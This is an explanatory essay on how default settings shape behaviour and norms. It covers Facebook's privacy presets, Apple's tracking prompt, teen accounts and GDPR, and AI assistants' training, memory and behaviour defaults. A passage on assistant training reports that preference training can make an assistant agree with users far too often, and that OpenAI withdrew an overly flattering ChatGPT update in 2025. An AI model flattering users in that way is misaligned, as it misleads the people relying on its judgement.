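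The researchers also asked about map apps, which people can give up without missing much socially. The average user wanted to be paid to give them up even if everyone else would lose them too, so a general dislike of technology companies can't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

The exact shares are uncertain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. The mass deactivation required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, so it never happened. Students in the Instagram study put its chances at 45% on average. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes.

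Still, many of these students used a platform because others did, while wishing that nobody did. A descriptive norm can therefore persist without approval. This differs from the pluralistic ignorance in the town where everyone privately resents the 20% tip. People there might stop tipping that much once they learned what the others thought. Students in a trap could know how everyone else felt and still lose out by quitting the platform on their own.

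Leaving together might not last either. Even after the researchers had asked the others to deactivate, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to do the same, so many would be tempted to return. A company can also make leaving harder by making non-users easier to spot. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue.

Outrage on social media could persist for the same reason. A user might post angrily because followers reward it, while wishing everyone would calm down. To test this, researchers could ask users how much they would pay to stop posting outrage themselves, and how much they would pay if everyone they follow stopped too.

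## Privacy settings and what people share

Social networks also set defaults for who can see what a user posts. In December 2009, Facebook changed its default settings so that users would share more openly and with more people. The next month its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people had become comfortable sharing this way and that the "social norm" had evolved.

### Facebook's presets from 2004 to 2014

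When Facebook opened in 2004, it divided its users by university. By default, everyone at a user's university could see the full profile, while outsiders saw little more than a name and a picture, according to *Assessing the Impact of Granular Privacy Controls on Content Sharing and Disclosure* (Cavusoglu, Phan and colleagues, 2016). This audience was narrower than on Myspace, a rival network where anyone could see a profile by default, but it still included thousands of students, staff and alumni. From 2006, Facebook gradually let in the general public.

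In December 2009, Facebook required its 350 million users to review their privacy settings. Facebook (2009) said that many had found the old choices confusing. The digital rights group EFF found that the review tool preselected "everyone" as the audience for posts by people who had kept the old default, "Your Networks and Friends". But users also gained the ability to choose a different audience for each post, which EFF had long asked for.

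Users could keep their old settings for ten kinds of information, such as photos and birthdays, but had no choice about other kinds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that Facebook had made every user's name, profile picture, gender, friend list, networks and followed pages public, overriding the choices of people who had restricted them. Its complaint, printed in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, gives the example of about 586,000 users who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile.

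Facebook reported that 35% of users had customised their settings when prompted, which its director of public policy called "an extraordinary number". The other 65%, about 228 million people, had not given informed consent, according to a press report summarised by IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals.

Zuckerberg made his remark at an awards ceremony on 8 January 2010, according to eWeek's *Facebook CEO*. Laboratorium's *Things Mark Zuckerberg Has Not Said* (2010), a blog post with a transcript, shows that headlines were wrong to claim he had declared privacy dead. He said that Facebook's role was to keep its system in line with current social norms, but he also said of the December change that "we decided that these would be the social norms now". So he described the norm as something Facebook had both followed and decided.

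According to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*, several public interest groups complained to the FTC about Facebook on 17 December 2009. Under the settlement that followed in November 2011, Facebook had to get users' explicit consent before overriding their privacy choices. In May 2014, the company narrowed a default on its own initiative, so that new users' first posts would go only to friends unless they chose otherwise. For most people, the default had been public. Facebook wrote in *Making It Easier to Share With Who You Want* (2014) that accidentally sharing with everyone is much worse than accidentally sharing only with friends, which is a reason to prefer a narrow default whatever the norm is.

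### What users did

In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2011. About once a year, they recorded what each profile showed to non-friends in the university's network.

| Information visible to strangers at the university | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
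| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Date of birth | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |

Until October 2009, users showed strangers less and less personal information. By November 2010, high schools, hometowns and favourite music had become more visible to strangers again, while dates of birth and political affiliations had continued to become less visible.

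Stutzman and colleagues attribute the difference to a second change, which Facebook made in April 2010. Facebook turned some parts of the profile, including hometown, education and favourite music, into links to public pages. The screen introducing the change let users link everything, postpone the decision or, in smaller type, choose pages one by one, but it had no button for refusing. The links were public by default, and the kinds of information that Facebook had converted became more visible.

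Every row of the table covers the same people over the same period. A general change in attitudes toward openness therefore can't easily explain why high schools became 17 percentage points more visible while dates of birth became 8 points less visible. People may have become more willing to share their high schools in particular, but that change would have had to coincide with Facebook's redesign.

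The earlier decline has more than one possible cause. Most of these users were undergraduates in 2005, and by 2009 many would have been looking for work or had employers who might look them up. Their relatives could also join Facebook by then. The researchers couldn't always tell whether someone had hidden information or deleted it, though surveys from the time suggest people were mostly changing their settings rather than deleting information. The users also came from one American university, so they can't represent everyone on Facebook.

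*Silent Listeners* also argues, from less direct evidence, that people were sharing more with their friends. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. So Zuckerberg may have been right that people were sharing more, but these users were showing less to strangers.

A larger study by New York University's engineering school, covering 1.4 million profiles in New York City, found that users turned towards privacy after his remark. The share who hid their friend list from strangers rose from 17% in March 2010 to 53% in June 2011, according to NYU-Poly's *Facebook Users Take a Sharp Turn Toward Privacy*. The researchers credit greater public awareness and easier settings. The settings may have mattered a great deal for friend lists, because the FTC alleged that Facebook had effectively hidden the friend list control after December 2009.

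Cavusoglu and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite view in Facebook data. After December 2009, the average user wrote more wall posts and fewer private messages, and the change lasted. But guarded users became more open, and open users became more guarded. Some convergence is likely whenever researchers group people by their past behaviour, since unusually open or guarded spells tend to end. The study also can't separate the effect of the wider preset from that of the new control over each post's audience. A user who can limit a post to close friends may post more often without being more willing to share with strangers.

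### Why the order of events matters

Until 2009, these students' profiles were visible to their whole university by default, so anyone who wanted to hide a date of birth had to change the setting. The decline in sharing therefore reflects users' choices to change the default. The increase in 2010 required much less action from users, and some may not have known about it. As with the messaging feature that most people leave on, changing a default is better evidence of what a person wants than keeping it.

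Public sharing of hometowns tripled from 2009 to 2011, but the hometown figures alone don't show that the norm changed. They could have looked the same if users had approved of the more public default, failed to notice it or given up resisting it. A company that makes a default more public and then cites the resulting behaviour as proof of a new norm is reasoning in a circle.

Zuckerberg could hardly have relied on such figures in January 2010, when the change was a month old. EFF quotes the technology site TechCrunch, which reported shortly before the change that most people did not share their posts with everyone.

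The studies at Carnegie Mellon and in New York, and the one by Cavusoglu and colleagues, recorded profiles and posts, not users' beliefs about what others shared or approved of. In *Facebook Privacy Settings*, boyd and Hargittai surveyed 18- and 19-year-olds in 2009 and 2010, and their results challenge the assumption that young people don't care about privacy. But caring about one's own privacy is a personal value, and it doesn't show what these teenagers expected of each other.

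### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple made one of the iPhone's default settings more private on 26 April 2021. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apps used to have access to it unless the user turned on a setting called Limit Ad Tracking, which few people did, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*. Apps now have to ask for access, and the user presses either "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". An app may not reward people who agree or withhold features from those who refuse.

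The new system is opt-in, because an app that never asks gets no identifier. People who see the prompt actively choose whether to share theirs.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect from records of billions of advertisements. In the United States, the trackable share of advertising traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. (One of the three researchers runs an advertising technology company.)

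Other estimates are much higher. Adjust, which measures app advertising, put the share of users who opt in at 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report* lists the share as 38% by the first quarter of 2026. AppsFlyer, a competitor, reported 50% four years after the launch, according to IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking*.

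These figures can differ without any of them being wrong, because saying yes to a prompt is only one of the conditions for tracking. As Kraft and colleagues set out, the user must also be an adult and must not have blocked all such requests in the phone's settings, and the app must actually ask. The trackable share is the product of four proportions:

trackable share = adults × requests not blocked × apps that ask × users who agree

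Suppose that adults account for 95% of use, that 80% of them have not blocked requests, that apps ask 60% of those who remain, and that 40% of the people asked agree. The trackable share is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 18%. One analyst could report 40% and another 18% for the same phones on the same day. (The four proportions are invented.)

Estimates also depend on which apps a company measures. In Adjust's figures for early 2026, 39% of users opted in to tracking by games and 26% to tracking by publications. Estimates that count advertisements instead of people give more weight to heavy phone users. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, still describe the evidence on consent as anecdotal.

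The wording matters too. Apple uses one prompt for tracking by other companies' apps and a different one when it asks permission to personalise its own advertisements. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults one of the two prompts at random, and the share who agreed was 12.4 percentage points lower for the prompt about other companies' apps. A commentator quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) points out that the button for refusing, "Ask App Not to Track", is at the top in that prompt but the refusal button is at the bottom in the prompt for Apple's own advertisements.

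In August 2026, Apple agreed with Germany's competition regulator to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording", including the word "track", from its tracking prompt. Mendes (2026), in *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt*, reports that developers in the EU can choose a new prompt from that version onwards. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, puts the number of countries at five and reports that apps will be able to ask again a year after a refusal. If the share of users who agree to tracking rises sharply in those countries but not elsewhere, the new design will be a more likely cause than a sudden change in Europeans' attitudes to tracking.

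All these figures measure how often users allow tracking, but not how common they think that choice is or whether they would criticise a friend for making it. A norm among users would have trouble forming anyway, since nobody sees what other people choose. Responses to the prompt do show that keeping the old default was poor evidence of consent. Most American traffic had been trackable, yet when apps began to ask, early estimates of the opt-in rate ranged from 11% to 16%.

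### Teenagers' accounts and European law

A private Instagram account shows its posts only to followers the user has approved. In July 2021, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16, or under 18 in some countries. Before that, it had asked young people to choose between a public and a private account. The company said that eight in ten young people kept the private default in tests. In September 2024, it began moving all users under 18 to "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and also limit who can contact the user.

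Meta, which owns Instagram, announced in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the new restrictions. But users of that age need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure reflects what teenagers and their parents want, as well as the trouble of asking. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves, would be a better measure of what teenagers want.

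Neither of Meta's figures measures what teenagers expect of each other. If most of a class now has private accounts, students might start to see a public one as careless or attention-seeking, and to think it rude to turn down a classmate's follow request.

European law has required private defaults more generally since May 2018. Under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must by default process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. It also must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual acts to allow it. A network that preselected "everyone" for its users' posts, as Facebook did in 2009, would now have difficulty complying.

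Ireland's data protection regulator fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, in both cases partly because children's accounts had been public by default. The decisions don't establish whether children came to expect more privacy once the settings changed. The regulator didn't need to know this, because Article 25 of the GDPR regulates default settings regardless of what users believe about each other.

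### Keeping a setting without accepting it

A user can disapprove of an open setting and still keep it, for at least three reasons. She may not know about it. *Silent Listeners* cites research in which social media users guessed that the audience for their posts was 27% of its true size. She may know about the setting but find it too much trouble to change. Or she may be resigned, believing that nothing she does will make a difference.

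In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 American internet users, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested for resignation by asking whether people agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and that they had come to accept having little. They found that 58% agreed with both statements. These people might leave every default setting unchanged, and a company could not tell from its records whether they were resigned or content.

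The reasons predict different responses to a change in the product:

| Why the user keeps an open setting | What should lead her to close it |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know about it | Telling her who can see her information |
| Changing it is too much trouble | A single button at a convenient moment |
| She thinks it would make no difference | Good evidence that the setting works |
| She has no objection | None of these |

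Apple's prompt both told people about tracking and made it easy to refuse, so the refusals don't show whether people had previously accepted tracking mainly because they didn't know about it or because refusing took effort. The prompt did less to counter resignation, since "Ask App Not to Track" sounds like a request that an app might ignore. Some people may press "Allow" because they assume companies will track them anyway.

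Survey researchers could also mistake resignation for a norm. A resigned user may say, correctly, that companies have nearly everyone's data. That is a belief about what is common, and she may hold it while thinking that the companies are wrong to have the data and that most people agree with her.

### Whether people get used to it

Objections may still fade. A person who has been resigned to a change for ten years might stop minding it, and someone who joined afterward has no earlier arrangement to miss. Facebook's News Feed, which gathered friends' activity on one page, drew mass protests when it appeared in 2006, and today most users would find a social network without a feed strange. But Facebook added privacy controls within days, so people may have got used to a milder version than the one they objected to.

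In experiments that Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein published in 2012, people were more willing to disclose sensitive information about themselves after learning that earlier respondents had done so. A preset that makes other people's information visible might have a similar effect, even on users who disliked the preset at first. The table of Carnegie Mellon profiles fits this to some extent, as high schools and hometowns were no less visible in 2011 than in 2010, but inertia would explain that equally well.

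Adjust's opt-in figures rose from 16% to 38% in five years, and its *ATT opt-in rates* lists better design and wording of the prompts as likely contributors. Developers have learned when and how to ask, so the rise may not reflect habituation. People could be agreeing more often with no change in what they think of tracking.

Two of the cases suggest that people get used to open defaults slowly, if at all. The Carnegie Mellon students still restricted access to their profiles over four years on a network that made them open by default. Apple's advertising identifier was available by default for more than eight years, from September 2012 to April 2021, and most people still refused when apps began asking to use it. We can't tell whether people objected less strongly than they would have at the start, because nobody asked them then.

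If people come to expect whatever a company has preset, a legal test based on users' expectations will permit more openness each time it is applied. In July 2009, Canada's privacy commissioner judged Facebook's presets partly by whether they fell within users' "reasonable expectations", and EFF argued that the December presets did not. The GDPR's test is whether the company needs the data for its purpose, which doesn't depend on what users have got used to.

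Facebook's change of May 2014 would have allowed a direct test of whether presets affect privacy norms. Most people who joined just before it started with a public preset, and people who joined just after it started with friends only. Researchers could have asked both groups, a year after joining, how many users they thought posted publicly and whether someone who did so deserved criticism. If the groups had differed in what they approved of, and not only in their own settings, that would have been evidence that a preset can change a privacy norm.

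## What is preset in an AI assistant

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have privacy presets much like those of a social network, and they also have presets for how they answer.

The default privacy settings determine whether the company may train its models on the user's conversations, whether the assistant remembers past conversations, and whether it can read the user's mail and files.

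Behaviour defaults are the presets for how an assistant answers. Suppose a student tells an assistant which laptop she plans to buy for college and asks whether it's a good idea. Because she hasn't said what sort of answer she wants, the defaults determine whether the reply is warm or matter-of-fact, and whether it fills two lines or two pages. They also affect how readily the assistant agrees with her plan and, if it suggests other laptops, which one it names first. Other defaults affect whether it asks about her budget before answering, offers to compare prices at the end or, if it has access to a shop, places the order.

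### Training on conversations

The companies' help pages describe the following settings for personal accounts:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On by default | On by default, with the choice shown at sign-up | On by default for adults until November 2026, when Google began to change the setting |
| Can the user refuse and keep a chat history? | Yes | Yes | Only since the November change |
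| Examples of what refusing doesn't prevent | Training on a conversation that the user rates | Use of earlier chats in training that has already begun | Training on a conversation that the user sends feedback about |

In ChatGPT, the switch is called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice recordings and extra material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, have separate controls. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

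Claude's training setting was opt-in until 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic then showed existing users a pop-up and required them to choose a setting by 8 October to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If they allowed training, Anthropic could keep their data for five years. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon*, a big blue "Accept" button opted the user in, and a smaller toggle let them opt out.

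This combined an active choice with a default. Everyone had to respond, but the quickest response allowed training. Someone who pressed "Accept" to get back to work would leave the same record as someone who wanted to help improve Claude. New users also find the option already switched on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. They can switch it off later, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that doing so doesn't remove their data from models Anthropic has already trained.

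Gemini used to have one switch, "Keep activity", for both chat history and training. According to Google, turning it off also disconnected Gemini from Gmail, Google Drive, Google Photos and several other services. A user who objected only to training therefore had to give up chat history and those connections too. Similarly, WhatsApp users who stop sending read receipts also stop receiving them.

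In November 2026, Google began replacing Gemini's "Keep activity" setting with separate settings for history and training. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that both are off by default. *Google zmienia zasady prywatności w Gemini* (iMagazine, 2026), which describes Google's notice to users, reports that for existing accounts both settings start on if "Keep activity" was on, and off if it was off. Both reports can be correct if McNeal's describes new accounts.

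Carrying over the old setting treats people who wanted only a chat history as if they had also agreed to training. Google could count how many of them now turn training off and keep their history. That count would be a minimum for the number who had objected all along, because some who object will not notice the new switch.

The change also made one setting less private. When history is off, Google will keep new chats for about two months, up from the earlier 72 hours given in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

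Work accounts have different presets. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business and education plans. The employer may also control settings that an individual would otherwise choose. Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) describes switches that let administrators decide whether employees may delete their Gemini conversations or have chats that Gemini doesn't save.

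### Memory and links to mail and files

With memory on, ChatGPT could answer the student's laptop question using a budget she mentioned months ago. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the sources ChatGPT can use include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory is on by default, according to Popular Science. Search Engine Journal (2025) reported that Gemini's use of past chats to personalise replies was also on by default when Google introduced it in August 2025. Where EU or UK data protection law applies, Google relies on the user's consent for memory.

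Memory settings can be hard to understand, even for users who look for them. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and turning memory off doesn't delete the chats. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Restore "Reference Chat History" Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, users complained that an update had removed a switch they relied on to keep saved memories while stopping ChatGPT from drawing on old conversations. One said OpenAI's support staff had claimed the option still existed.

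Users usually choose whether to link an AI assistant to their other accounts. For example, Google's Personal Intelligence, which personalises Gemini with data from Google's other apps, is opt-in. But opting in can have effects outside the assistant. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reports that Google will use this data for advertising if the feature is on. Google says in its privacy notice from the same month that it does not use Gemini chats themselves to show ads.

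These links also affect people who never agreed to them. If the student connects her mailbox, the assistant can read what her friends wrote to her. Her friends can't see that she has connected it. They might come to assume that an assistant reads everything they send, or they might think it rude to connect a mailbox without telling anyone. Researchers could ask people about both beliefs.

### AI features in other products

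Some people get an AI assistant without looking for one. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples of AI features that companies added to 53 existing apps and programs. On Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, a long press on the power button opens Gemini. The WhatsApp search bar for finding contacts and conversations now also leads to Meta's assistant. Snapchat kept its assistant above users' conversations with friends, and users could not remove it.

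The power button has a default in the strict sense, but many of the other examples are about how prominent a feature is. In Notion, a note-taking program, AI features took up almost a third of the toolbar, but users still had to click on one. Beignon and colleagues contrast this with the setting for training on users' data, which was often hard to find. On X, turning it off took five steps.

The researchers gathered the examples from their own apps, friends and social media, and note that the collection isn't representative. It also doesn't show whether the designs increased use. A button in every program might make people think everyone else uses AI, by the same kind of inference as in the giving experiments. But an unwanted button could also suggest that the company is struggling to find users, much as a new speed sign suggested that drivers were speeding in Bogard's experiment.

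Google also trains AI on data from its search engine. *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that Google was rolling out a setting to control this. At the end of November, *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026) said a switch for search history was still to come.

### Where an assistant's manner comes from

A programmer can set a preselected tip by typing a number. An assistant's manner comes mostly from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which leaves it able to write in many styles. They then train it to prefer some replies to others. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict their choices. This second model gives each reply a score *r*, so that:

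chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

The developers then adjust the assistant so that it produces replies with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, ideal training changes the odds of producing A instead of B as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) ÷ *β*)

Suppose reply A agrees with the user, reply B disagrees, and the original model produces each half the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons, the difference in scores is 0.2. With a *β* of 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the assistant agrees 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters has become a strong default, although nobody decided that the assistant should agree so often. (The numbers are invented, and real training uses many kinds of replies and several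 sources of scores.)

McKenzie and colleagues' participants took a default to be the view of whoever set it. That inference is less reliable for an AI assistant's behaviour defaults, because some are by-products of training that the company would rather not have.

Developers also give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, which it receives before the user's first message. For example, in the system prompt it published for Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic told the model not to begin a reply by praising the user's question. A company can change this text without retraining the model.

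The companies also publish rules for how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's are in Claude's constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, for instance to produce example conversations and to judge replies. But an assistant may not follow the published rules. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it had made the assistant too flattering, although the Model Spec already had a rule against flattery. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check.

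Other defaults come from product teams' judgements about what will seem polite. For *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 people who work on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The interviewees described shaping users' expectations through default settings, tone and limits on what a device does unprompted. One said their team followed data protection law but would "soften the tone" of announcements about recording. Some treated a user's long silence as a sign of discomfort and adjusted the product. The interviews show what designers try to do, but learning whether users' expectations change as intended would require a study of users.

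### What operators and users can override

Many people use these models through another company's product, such as a shop's customer service chat. Anthropic calls that company an operator, and OpenAI calls it a developer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let the company change many of the assistant's defaults through written instructions, and let users change some of the rest. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Its advice on matters such as style ranks last, so the assistant may depart from it when the user seems from context to want something else.

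Claude's constitution says users may ask for blunt or harsh feedback, so tact is a default they can change. Honesty is much less negotiable, and the constitution doesn't allow Claude to mislead people to be tactful. Suppose an online writing course uses Claude, and a student asks whether his job application letter is ready to send. If the letter never mentions which job he wants, Claude should tell him so, tactfully by default or bluntly if he asks for that.

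| Instructions that Claude has received | A reply that would follow the rules |
|---|---|
| None about tone | The letter is clear and well organised. Before you send it, name the job, which you haven't mentioned yet. |
| The course asks for encouragement | Your opening is lively, and you're nearly there! Just add which job you're applying for. |
| The course asks for encouragement, and the student asks for bluntness | No. You never say which job you want. |
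| The course forbids harsh feedback, and the student asks for bluntness | It isn't ready yet, because it doesn't name the job. |

The tone changes from row to row, but every reply tells the student about the missing job. Under the constitution, an operator such as the course can't have Claude call every letter ready. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should do this even if it can't say why it can't help.

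The model receives the course's instructions and the student's message as text and replies according to what it learned in training. It doesn't apply the rule the way a payment terminal applies a percentage, so it may give too much weight to the request for encouragement and call the letter ready anyway.

Users can also leave standing instructions, called custom instructions in ChatGPT and "Instructions for Gemini" in Gemini. For some actions, Google has turned a behaviour default into a setting that lets users choose how often Gemini asks permission before it acts. The options are "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow".

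### What carries over from earlier products

The evidence from earlier products applies most directly to an assistant's default settings. People may leave training or memory on for the same reasons they left their Facebook profiles open, which ranged from not knowing about the setting to having no objection to the default.

The earlier results are a weaker guide to behaviour defaults. A customer who sees a preselected 20% tip can also see the buttons for 15% and 10%, but the student who asks about a laptop sees only one reply, not the more critical one she might have had. She can override the default with a sentence, which is less work than finding a menu, but she first has to suspect that a different answer was available. A company could offer an active choice of tone at sign-up, but it would be harder to offer one for every judgement in every reply.

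The preselected tip also comes without an argument. An assistant that recommends tipping 20% can explain that café wages are low. If this convinces the customer, she has changed her mind about what is right, and might keep tipping 20% even where no tip is preselected. But she can also check the argument and reject it, so a default that comes with reasons could have a stronger or weaker effect than one without.

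Two people with the same settings may also get different replies, because they word their questions differently or the assistant remembers different things about them. This makes a behaviour default hard to observe. Anyone can see what a payment terminal preselects by looking once, but if an assistant asks before acting in 90% of cases, someone who tested it 100 times would typically find that it asked in 84% to 96% of the tests. Users see only their own conversations, so they are unlikely to work out what the assistant usually does for others.

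A company can change an assistant's default behaviour for all users overnight, which leaves no majority on the old default for newcomers to copy. Users may learn about the change only by noticing it, whereas Facebook asked its users to review their privacy settings in 2009. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a change in how people use it may not spread by imitation the way a visible messaging feature might.

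Finally, many people share the same few models, sometimes through products with different names. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different career adviser, and each adviser leans towards or away from risky jobs, typically by 5 points on some scale. If the leans are independent and balanced, they mostly cancel out, and the average advice is typically off by only about 0.16 points. If all 1,000 people consult one assistant with a lean of 5 points, the average advice is off by 5 points. Personalisation would reduce this error only if it changed the lean, not just the examples and tone.

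### How many people change the presets

The companies' help pages don't give the share of users who turn off training or memory, write standing instructions, or change the settings for when the assistant asks permission. Figures from earlier products, such as search engines and read receipts, vary too much to provide a reliable estimate.

Another preset is the choice of model. Until August 2025, ChatGPT's paying users had to pick from a menu to use a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. That month, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a few days later that the share of Plus subscribers using reasoning models each day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%.

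The increase suggests that most subscribers had been keeping the default model, even though they paid for access to the others in the menu. OpenAI also changed how much people could use these models at about the same time, so the new default may not account for the whole increase. Many people would rather leave a technical decision like the choice of model to the company, and they may care more about who can train on their conversations.

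## How assistants change users' wording, opinions and moral judgements

Word choice is probably the easiest of an assistant's behaviour defaults to trace in its users. Early versions of ChatGPT wrote "delve" far more often than people did, though presumably few users asked for it. If people then start to say "delve", researchers can count how often. Changes in opinions and moral judgements are harder to detect because researchers have to ask people about them.

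### Machine text on the web

A growing share of what people read online comes from AI models. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language web pages from a public archive, dating from January 2021 to July 2026. In the latest sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

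Both figures are approximate. Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, says in its methodology that the program flagged about 1% of pages even before ChatGPT existed, so roughly a tenth of the 10% could be false alarms. The 35% describes only the 10 to 15% of pages that carry a publication date.

Words and punctuation that AI models favour have become more common too. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes appeared about five times per 10,000 words in the samples from 2023 and 2024, and 11 times in those from early 2026. A set of words that includes "pivotal" and "tapestry" rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000, mostly during 2023. The figure of 12 is probably based on few pages, since it could include only dated pages from the previous few months.

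In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used more than 880,000 texts to measure how much writing varies. In one part of the study, three AI models polished stories and research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. The models mostly kept the meaning but made the texts more alike. Across datasets and models, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%, which means the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, fell by 11 to 29%. The instructions were neutral, such as to improve clarity or fluency, so the fall reflects what the models do when nobody asks for a particular style.

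Variance also fell after ChatGPT's release in large sets of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In the abstracts, it was already falling, but the decline became almost three times as fast. Changes in the amount of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance in the stories and abstracts, but in the news articles this link could be due to chance. The figures show an immediate drop only in the news articles, although Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, describes a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared.

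Pasting in text rewritten by a model could produce such a decline by itself. Suppose a model rewrites 30% of all texts and halves the variance among them without changing their average complexity. The variance of the whole collection is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85% of what it was, even though nobody's own style has changed.

### Words that people say themselves

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, because people can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of unscripted talk from 824,634 episodes. To find the words ChatGPT favours, the team had OpenAI's models polish texts written by people and compared how often each word appeared before and after.

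They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said these words if ChatGPT had never appeared. For each favoured word, they took other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and weighted them so that their average frequency matched the favoured word's as closely as possible before November 2022. The average for later months, with the same weights, was their estimate. If the estimate is that 100 episodes a month will contain "delve" and 144 do, the word is 44% above its synthetic control.

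That was the actual rise in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). As a check, the team applied the method to words that ChatGPT should not have affected, and only about 1% of them changed that much.

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
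| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in education podcasts could be chance, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. But other words also became more common in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 did so, 13 of them clearly, while eight became less common, two of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than before.

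The later fall of "delve" has two possible causes. It began around mid-2024, when OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, to free users, and later models use the word less than people do. Speakers may therefore have encountered it less often. But by then many people had also learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of machine writing, and speakers may have dropped it to avoid sounding like a chatbot. This second explanation would involve a norm, because speakers would be acting on a belief about what listeners disapprove of. Yakura and colleagues find it plausible, but they counted words and did not ask anyone about beliefs. Researchers could test it by looking at words that newer models also stopped using but that the public never linked to AI. If people stopped saying those too, fear of disapproval can't be the main reason.

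The team also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Because the synonyms were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference.

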